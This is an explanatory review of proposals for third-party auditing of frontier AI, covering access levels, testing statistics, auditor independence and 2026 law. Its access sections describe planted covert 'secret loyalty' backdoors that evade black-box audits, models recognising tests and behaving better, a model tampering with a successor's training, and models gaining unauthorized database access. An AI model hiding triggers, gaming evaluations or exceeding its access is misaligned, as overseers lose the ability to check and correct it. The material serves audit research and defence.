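# What audit and governance scholars propose for third-party auditing of frontier AI

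## What a third-party audit examines and who acts on the result

In a third-party audit of frontier AI, people who do not work for an AI company examine its most capable models and its safety practices. Frontier AI models are highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could threaten public safety by causing severe harm, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Outside inspection is routine in finance, aviation and medicine, but in AI it is recent and mostly voluntary. Since 2022, a group of scholars in law, computer science and AI governance has been working out how it should run.

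Several AI companies have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they promise stricter safeguards or a halt. A company has an interest in reporting that a new model is below its threshold. Audit and governance scholars ask who checks that report and who must act if the check contradicts it.

### Who counts as a third party

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats an audit as a comparison of a product's actual behavior with clearly stated expectations, standards and claims. It sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products, as many in-house AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, a party that has a contract with the company, typically a customer, checks the product or hires someone to do it, as when a city buys facial recognition software and tests it for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly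 independent body checks the product, usually against standards that existed before the audit began, as when the US Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool before sale. The company being audited is called the auditee.

The same authors also distinguish internal oversight, by people with a job or contract at the auditee, from external oversight, by people with neither. A consultant whom an AI company hires to audit it may therefore count as a third party without providing external oversight. Other papers use these terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired consultant an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired, while *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the same consultant as second-party.

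The terminology matters because hired or contracted evaluators do much of the work on frontier models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies typically give outsiders access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Raji and colleagues conclude that readers learn little from an audit's label until they know the arrangements behind it.

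### From a test result to a deployment decision

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest early argument for checking the models themselves, not just the hospitals or banks that use them. It starts from three problems.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared abruptly in several language models. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but the argument does not depend on them alone, because users also improve a model's abilities after release by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), connecting it to tools, or asking it to reason step by step.

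The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Users find prompts that get around its refusals, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant then follows. The proliferation problem is that copies of a model can spread beyond its developer's control. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model (the learned numbers that make it work) in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

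A regulator who looks only at the point of use therefore acts too late. Someone can steal a model before its release, and a dangerous ability may appear in a product that no sector regulator covers. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that no deployed model yet had capabilities as severe as those they feared. Evidence for their concern has since grown. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

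The 2023 proposal has three parts. The first is a process in which experts, companies and civil society write safety standards. The second is visibility for regulators, through disclosure rules, whistleblower protection, and audits that regulators conduct themselves or delegate to third parties. The third is a way to secure compliance, which could be voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that fines companies or bars them from the market, or a licence required to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to train one.

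For the outside scrutiny itself Anderljung and colleagues set five conditions:

- Auditors and red-teamers (people who test a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave) need enough experience with leading models to draw out what a model can do.
- They need enough access to test the model much as a real user would meet it.
- They need money, information and time in proportion to the risk, since a shallow audit gives false assurance.
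- Their results must reach the public or an appropriate regulator, with care for sensitive details.
- The process must let outsiders assess a change to a released model before the company makes it.

The condition on updates may be the hardest to meet. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of a change. They want findings to include the assumptions behind them and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

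Suppose a company trains a general-purpose assistant and reports that its capabilities fall below the threshold for biological weapons risk. Outside testers try to extract dangerous help from it and compare that help with what a person could obtain without the model, because only the added risk counts. If the assistant can answer school-level biology questions but little beyond them, and later enhancement is very unlikely to change this, the assessment finds no severe risk. The company can then release the assistant without extra restrictions under frontier AI rules.

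Suppose the testers find that an AI assistant can read and combine the scientific literature as well as a person, but produces no new insights. They have found no severe risk, but they are notably uncertain about what the model might do with better fine-tuning. The company would then keep the weights away from high-risk parties and watch for new enhancement methods, perhaps for twelve months, before anyone treats the model as safe. If the assistant helps design vaccines but can also, without strong safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity, it has some severe risks and some safe uses. The company may release it with identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and bans on certain applications, and someone has to test whether those measures work. If the assistant can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture on its own, the company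 does not deploy it, guards it against theft and considers deleting it.

None of these categories is permanent. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lighter assessment about every three months and before any large update. They also want companies to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, which is impossible once its weights are public.

In this scheme, the auditor supplies a finding but does not decide alone. A protocol agreed beforehand determines which deployment rule follows from the finding. The company follows that rule, and a regulator may punish a company that does not, or refuse it a licence. The scheme has two weaknesses. The paper acknowledges that it cannot say where "sufficiently dangerous" begins. It also does not settle who assigns the category when the auditor and the company interpret the same result differently, and a company that assigns its own category could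 accept every finding and still release the model.

The power to act on a finding can also have no effect in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a US proposal that would require CAISI, a federal AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

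*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper, lists six requirements for outside scrutiny, abbreviated ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means looking for unknown dangers as well as running standard tests, because a company can game standard tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

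### Three layers of audit

The call for a searching attitude is hard to reconcile with defining an audit as a comparison against stated expectations, and in 2023 there were few agreed expectations for language models. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) address this by separating compliance audits, which check a system against a standard, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about what might go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone cannot give adequate assurance, and propose outside audits at three layers.

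| Audit | What the auditor examines | What it produces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The company's procedures, incentives, risk management and division of responsibilities | A full report to management and directors, usually confidential, with selected evidence for law enforcers and for developers who build on the model | Risks that emerge only once a model is in use |
| Model | The model after initial training and before release, including its training data | An account of its capabilities and limits, for redesign and for developers who build on it | Harms that depend on context, such as unjust discrimination |
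| Application | A product built on the model: whether its purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended uses, and how it affects people over time | Logs of its effects, with results public at least in summary | Faults further up the chain, such as poor sourcing of training data |

If a model performs badly for one social group, a model audit can trace the fault to gaps in the training data. It cannot determine whether unlawful discrimination will result, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. An application audit of a hiring tool built on the model can determine this, and can also check whether the tool's developer took account of the limits recorded in the model audit. The hiring tool's logs then go back to the company that made the model, and a governance audit establishes whether anyone there is responsible for acting on them, since the other two audits have no effect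 if nobody acts on the results.

Mökander and colleagues had a wide range of social harms in mind. They propose that model audits assess performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, none of which is a dangerous capability as *Frontier AI Regulation* uses the term. But they offer these four as examples, and tests of whether a model helps with weapons would fit into the model layer. The decision to treat a result as below a threshold belongs to the governance layer.

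Companies have so far offered outsiders only part of that layer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety policies on criteria including external audit. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for committing to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic, which promises roughly annual third-party reviews but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", scored 75%. OpenAI scored 50%. It has outsiders test its safeguards but does not promise an audit of whether it follows its own framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. A review of procedure can establish that a company held the meeting its policy calls for, but not that the meeting reached a defensible answer about a threshold.

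Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions, since a model can cause harm without being released to the public. Under their proposal, boards and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

Mökander and colleagues acknowledge limits to their scheme. A test may not measure what it is meant to measure. TruthfulQA uses 817 questions in 38 subject areas to score a model's truthfulness as a percentage, but a high score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialized field. A score used as a proxy for the ability to cause a pandemic has the same problem. Mökander and colleagues leave open who should conduct the audits, and admit that without institutions to back it, a claim that a system has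 been audited is hard to verify and may do harm. Audits cannot address some risks. Defenders must close every hole because an attacker needs only one, and the loss of translators' jobs to capable models is a matter for politics. Governance audits also make sense only while few companies can train such models, an assumption that Anderljung and colleagues share.

### Entrenchment and timing

One objection to writing all this into law is that it would protect the dominant companies. Compliance costs burden small firms most, and a licensing regime could concentrate power in the few firms that hold licences. The authorship of *Frontier AI Regulation* gives this concern some support. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, although the title page says that authorship implies no endorsement by any employer.

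Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They would confine the rules to a small class of resource-intensive models, subsidize smaller developers' compliance costs, and give government the power to stop abuses of market dominance. To keep industry from capturing the regulator, they suggest independent expertise, staff rotation, and waiting periods before officials may work for the companies they regulated. These measures are reasonable, but they depend on legislators adopting them along with the licences, and large companies will have more influence over the final text than small ones.

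The other objection is that regulation could come too early and write into law tests that later prove useless. The 2023 paper largely accepts this. It calls for early investment in standards and regular updates to requirements, and would reserve licensing for activities where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating in stages. Lawmakers would first require companies to follow broad principles, with regulators and third parties watching closely how they comply, and would add detailed rules as knowledge improves. Outside auditors would therefore matter most early on, when there are few detailed rules to check compliance against, which is another reason to want risk audits as well as compliance audits.

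Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that legislation in 2023 and 2024 had run a high risk of being ineffective, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. That objection was fair in 2023 but is much weaker now that incidents are on record, and Amodei has since called for mandatory testing.

### What the law requires in late 2026

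Existing law mostly requires companies to examine themselves and disclose what they find. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories also commit to using independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they search and find nobody qualified. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Large developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they do not have to use any. According to Singer and colleagues, the law has inspired similar frameworks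 in New York and Illinois, and California still needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

At the federal level, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for qualified independent evaluators and for government power to block dangerous deployments. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). On November 30 Amodei published a further outline with five branches of regulation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Sacks had already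 attacked an earlier bill, which he said Anthropic had written, on the grounds that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A minimum for revenue or spending, like the one in Anthropic's June framework, would answer much of that complaint. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects the new Congress to want stricter rules than the president will sign.

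## What auditors need to see

A law requiring outside evaluation means little until someone specifies what the evaluators may examine. At the start of 2024, outside evaluators of leading models were mostly limited to sending inputs to a model, reading its outputs, and consulting a short public summary of how the company had built it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an audit needs more access than this.

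### Five kinds of access

The paper distinguishes five kinds of access, each of which makes different tests possible.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the model's outputs | Standard question sets; attempts to provoke a failure, by hand or by automated search |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Searches that use this information to find failures faster |
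| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model's internals, but no means of copying its weights | Searches guided by the model's internal calculations; study of how it represents concepts; fine-tuning |
| White-box | The whole model, weights included | The same tests, with the ability to copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results | Checks of data and methods; tests aimed at gaps in the company's own |

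The first four kinds of access run from shallow to deep. Outside-the-box access covers records about the model, and a company can combine it with any of the others. De facto white-box access matters most for policy because auditors can run every test that full white-box access permits while the weights stay on the company's servers. A company that objects to handing over its weights can therefore still accept white-box tests.

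Outside-the-box access mainly helps auditors know where to look. An auditor who knows that a company trained its model on the judgments of an unrepresentative group can test for the biases that group is likely to have passed on. Researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Access to the company's code also saves time, since finding the right settings for fine-tuning a large model can take weeks or months.

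### What queries can and cannot show

Auditors can show that a model can fail by finding one harmful output, but they can't rule out failure by collecting harmless ones, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues state more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 10,000 randomly chosen user prompts, and it handles all of them safely (these numbers are illustrative and not from the paper). If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A model that answers 10 million such prompts a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. To rule out rates above one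 in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million clean results.

Even that conclusion covers only prompts like those in the sample. Someone trying to misuse a model does not choose prompts at random, and a model could pass all 10,000 tests but still misbehave whenever a prompt contains a particular rare phrase.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a May 2026 experiment, tested a case of this kind. The researchers trained language models to covertly serve one party's interests under a particular condition, then tried to detect the loyalty with five black-box techniques. They varied how much the auditor knew in advance and ran each technique 30 times on each model at each level of knowledge. At the three lowest levels, auditors did not know which party the model served, and the detection rate was 0% for every technique and every trained model. This was true even at the third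 level, where auditors knew the condition that activated the behavior. Petri, a tool that automates test conversations with a model, also could not reliably tell the disloyal models from ordinary ones.

Thirty runs are few, since a technique that fails in all of them could still have a success rate of nearly 10%. Every technique failed on every model, which is stronger evidence than one technique failing on one model. But the researchers planted the behavior themselves, and the failure of black-box techniques does not show that white-box techniques would have succeeded.

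Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate what internal evidence could add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently when users reveal that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no usable record of the user's politics and so cannot adapt its answers to them, even in conversations the auditor never tried.

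This evidence also has limits, so it can strengthen a claim of safety but not prove it. The classifier may be too simple to read information that the model stores in a complicated form. Even if the classifier succeeds, the model may not use the information it finds. The auditor also trains the classifier on a sample of conversations, so untested cases remain a problem. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis of a model's workings to large systems.

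Auditors who can fine-tune a model can find out what dangerous knowledge the model retains despite its safety training. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can remove almost all refusals. This access matters most for models whose weights are public or might be stolen.

White-box access also lets an auditor test the parts of a system separately. When an assistant declines to help with a pathogen, a black-box tester may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or had its answer blocked by a separate filter. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

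### When queries are enough

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum auditors should have, and that it has its own advantages. Auditors observe the model's behavior directly in its outputs, whereas what they infer from its code or training data may not match that behavior. The company does not have to reveal proprietary technology. The same test works on systems built in different ways and remains valid when the company changes its training methods. Black-box tests are also cheap enough to repeat continually, and auditors can run them before release and on hypothetical cases.

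Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much further access it needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, as a court does, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. In the illustration above, 10,000 clean results would not disturb a presumption that the model is safe. They would overturn a presumption that it fails more than 3 times in 10,000, but not a presumption that it fails more than once in a million. Policymakers choose the presumption and the tolerable error rate, and those choices determine the evidence required.

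The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient. Auditors cannot learn from queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, so they will often need grey-box access or information from other sources. Casper and colleagues want deeper access when someone wants closer scrutiny, but they do not demand white-box access for every audit. They also want disclosure of the access and methods behind every result.

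They do differ over the starting point. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to the details of each. Their case study is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An auditor of such a tool wants to know how often it selects people from different groups, and can measure that from a large sample of outputs. Casper and colleagues have the better argument for frontier models, because an auditor of dangerous capabilities wants to know the worst that a model can do for a determined user.

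Experiments published in November 2026 suggest that what auditors need depends on the task. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports three case studies that vary these three resources. Data and computing power were the key factors in estimating a model's fairness gap (the difference in its treatment of two groups). Access to models' internal activity helped in detecting lies by language models of up to 72 billion parameters, but most of the benefit came from the last internal layer alone. With minimal access, the detectors' performance varied substantially between models, so an access requirement based on one model might be wrong for another.

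Internal access did not seem to help when the lies differed from those the detectors had trained on. The researchers suggest that the detectors had specialized in the kind of deception they had seen. An auditor looking for dangerous behavior that nobody has yet described would be in the same situation. This finding counts most against the case for white-box audits, although it comes from one task and benchmark data.

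The researchers conclude that plentiful data and computing power can sometimes make up for shallow access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, however, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude that even with a full description of the training data, a hidden trigger would be very hard to find without white-box access. Both conclusions can be right, because a fairness gap is an average that auditors can estimate more precisely with more data, while a hidden trigger may never appear in the data.

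### Deeper access without leaks

Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to resist giving auditors deeper access. A leak could expose trade secrets, and stolen weights could let other people misuse the model. Even grey-box access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, and a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

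The technical solution they propose is an interface that lets auditors run analyses on the company's servers. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way without giving them the model's weights. In another version, auditors receive a mock model and mock data, develop tests on them, and submit the tests for the company to run on the real model.

Deciding which results may leave the server is hard. Releasing a small subset of the weights may be harmless, but certain combinations of weights and internal activity could allow someone to reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a company can object to a particular request and someone else rules on the objection. They describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem.

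Companies could give auditors physical access by bringing them on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Auditors in a secure room at an AI company could work more freely than through an interface, but they would have to be there in person.

The legal safeguards against leaks come from financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses, written terms of engagement and conflict-of-interest rules hold auditors accountable. Casper and colleagues argue that with such rules an auditor need not pose a greater risk of leaks than an employee, and perhaps poses less, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But they doubt that companies could enforce these rules on auditors as firmly as on employees unless outside law backed them.

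Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like companies, have information to keep confidential. If a company sees an evaluator's test questions, it can train the model to pass them. An interface that shows the company everything the auditor does would therefore make the test unreliable, even if it protected the model's weights.

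Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, suggests that a third party could read material too sensitive to publish and report only their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose showing some information on site to only part of the audit team, and using AI systems to summarize material that nobody outside the company may see. Using AI summaries only partly solves the problem, because the auditor then has to establish that they are accurate.

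These protections remain largely untested on closed models. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. The evidence for its value came from models whose weights were already public. They also warned that some privacy-preserving tools needed to become more efficient and easier to use before companies could rely on them at scale.

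### Grading access and grading confidence

Scholars define "grey-box" access differently, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone what an auditor was able to do. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to a product's logs and instructions but not to the model's internals.

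Charnock and colleagues try to fix this by separately describing access to the model, information about it, and time. They then combine these into three levels and match each level to standards in the EU's Code of Practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without refusals or filters, with the model's written reasoning visible | An outline of training topics, the system's standing instructions, and the company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
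| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and next-word probabilities | Also detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also full access to internals and safety filters | Also a detailed breakdown of training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a decision to deploy depends on the result. Even AL1 gives an evaluator far more access than a paying customer gets. They believe companies can clearly provide AL2 today.

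Testing time may be the easiest thing to improve. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. Short testing windows were still a complaint in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). A longer window causes delay, and the company may keep changing the model while evaluators test it.

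Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. For the most advanced companies, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a broader view of risk across the company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

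An audit with a high level of access can still provide little assurance. A company could give evaluators AL3 access to a model that differs from the one it uses internally, and unless the evaluators could check this themselves, their findings would deserve little confidence. The higher levels of assurance therefore require governance records, data on how the company allocates its computing power, and staff interviews, as well as access to the model.

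### Access before the model is finished

Most outside testing has been done on the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that this is too late. Companies use models internally long before they sell them, and some of the worst risks may arise then. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs, and testing the model alone cannot reveal gaps in them. Apollo's main example is the recent Hugging Face incident, which it says arose during development, long before a test of the final version could have caught it.

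Evaluation awareness makes late testing even less reliable. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave better during the test. This also undermines the 10,000-prompt illustration, because prompts that a model recognizes as a test are no longer like those of ordinary users. Apollo wants white-box access partly because a model's internal activity might reveal that it has recognized a test. The November experiments on lie detection make it uncertain whether such detectors would work on unfamiliar cases.

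Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it conducts such evaluations, and three people who co-wrote the 2024 black-box paper worked there. But others have reached similar conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute has argued for testing at intervals across a model's life, for instance when a model in training surpasses the previous best or when a company connects a released model to new tools. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend continuous assessment by evaluators with the same access as company staff who do similar work. They would start with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned.

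Tests of the released product are still useful after inspection during development. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often observe behavior that never emerges in controlled testing. They usually have only black-box access, which is enough to observe this behavior.

### Access is not evidence

By September 2026, leading companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful. The objection in its title applies to every level of access. An evaluator who reads internal logs for a month and finds no sign of sabotage is much like the auditor who runs 10,000 prompts and finds no problems. The strength of the evaluator's finding depends on which logs they read, how likely the method was to detect sabotage, and whether anyone tested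 the method on known cases.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any safety evaluation what the evaluators measured and which claims the measurement supports. In Batalis's example from biology, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and report that the treatment suppresses its production. But they measured only the amount present, which could also fall if the cells break the protein down faster. Similarly, a low score on a weapons test may mean that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that it refused, or that the testers did not know how to elicit the capability. Deeper access helps separate these explanations, but only if the evaluator designs a test that does so.

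This corrects the case for access more than it rebuts it. Casper and colleagues themselves ask for disclosure of an auditor's methods as well as the access behind them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Under its design, evaluators start from the company's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them, which at least settles in advance what a result would be evidence for.

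Limited access can prevent an audit from reaching a result. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access during a four-month pilot, in which Apollo was to examine whether models might act against users and whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo may now be unable to answer either question.

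## Who chooses, pays and controls the auditor

OpenAI could narrow Apollo's access because OpenAI set the terms of the pilot. Raji and colleagues had warned about arrangements of this kind in 2022, after surveying 13 audit schemes from other fields, including organic food labeling, nursing homes and company accounts. They compared the schemes on five design features:

- Target and scope: what triggers an audit and which questions it covers.
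- Independence: who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate between clients.
- Privileges: what the auditor may enter or read, and what protects the auditor from retaliation.
- Professional standards: the training, methods and accreditation that auditors need.
- Follow-up: whether anyone must fix the problems or publish the results.

Some scholars argue that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from self-assessment if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and has few obligations after the audit. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, came close to this when it hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. ORCAA reviewed the documentation for one of HireVue's assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue controlled the publicity and made people sign a nondisclosure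 agreement before they could read the results.

In other industries, though, auditees often pay their auditors. The auditee selects and pays the auditor in six of the ten third-party schemes in the survey, including audits of US company accounts and safety tests of children's products. All six also require accreditation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an accreditation program for frontier AI auditors.

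### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence on payment comes from a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers split 473 plants into two groups. One group went on choosing and paying its auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

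Raji and colleagues mention only the change in who paid, but technicians also took second measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The trial therefore can't show how much a central fund would achieve on its own. It is also unclear what the equivalent of a second measurement would be in AI. A technician can repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators can examine the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

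Other studies in the survey had similar findings on auditor selection. Car owners who can choose their inspector favor lenient ones. Emissions-testing stations with more opportunities to sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. The most famous case is Enron, which paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Enron's accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion, which many observers blame on Andersen's fear of losing the client.

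Familiarity can have a similar effect. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. The evidence that rotating auditors helps is mixed. US law requires accounting firms to rotate the lead partner on an audit. One study of such rotations found few benefits, although companies corrected more of their published accounts in the first two years after a change. A new auditor must also rebuild the predecessor's knowledge of the client. That would be a serious drawback in frontier AI, where few people could take over.

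Control over what an auditor sees can matter as much as who pays the auditor. One study found that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations when it audited factories, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

None of this evidence concerns AI, and Raji and colleagues concede that they drew it selectively from very different fields. They also note that the features may interact, so access, for instance, may help only if the auditor is independent.

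### Boards, funds and public auditors

The scholars' main remedy is an oversight board for AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of public companies. An AI board could set the scope and standards of audits, discipline auditors, require rotation and forbid auditors to sell other services to their clients. The accounting board's record is encouraging, since its inspections led some lower-quality auditors to leave the market.

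Raji and colleagues would also have a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or pay auditors from a central fund. They prefer accreditation to government licences because licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners and has an uncertain effect on quality. They would have auditors file every result in a register, with summaries available to the public or to vetted applicants. This would stop companies from using nondisclosure agreements to keep unwelcome reports secret.

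Brundage and colleagues propose conflict-of-interest rules that leave more of the existing market in place. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people moving between AI companies and audit organizations, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation, and government would have final approval of its standards. The proposal calls only for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors, which makes it weaker than the 2022 proposal on the point where the experimental evidence is best. Several of Brundage's coauthors work at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI companies' models, so they have both practical experience of these arrangements and a stake in them.

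Government could avoid the payment problem by doing the audits itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk US industries. Public bodies were more involved where harm to outsiders could be severe, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and checks were expensive. In aviation, officials help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials check the auditors.

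Advanced AI looks more like aviation on these criteria. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security. A large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of public employees for this. Public budgets and industry fees would together fund the system.

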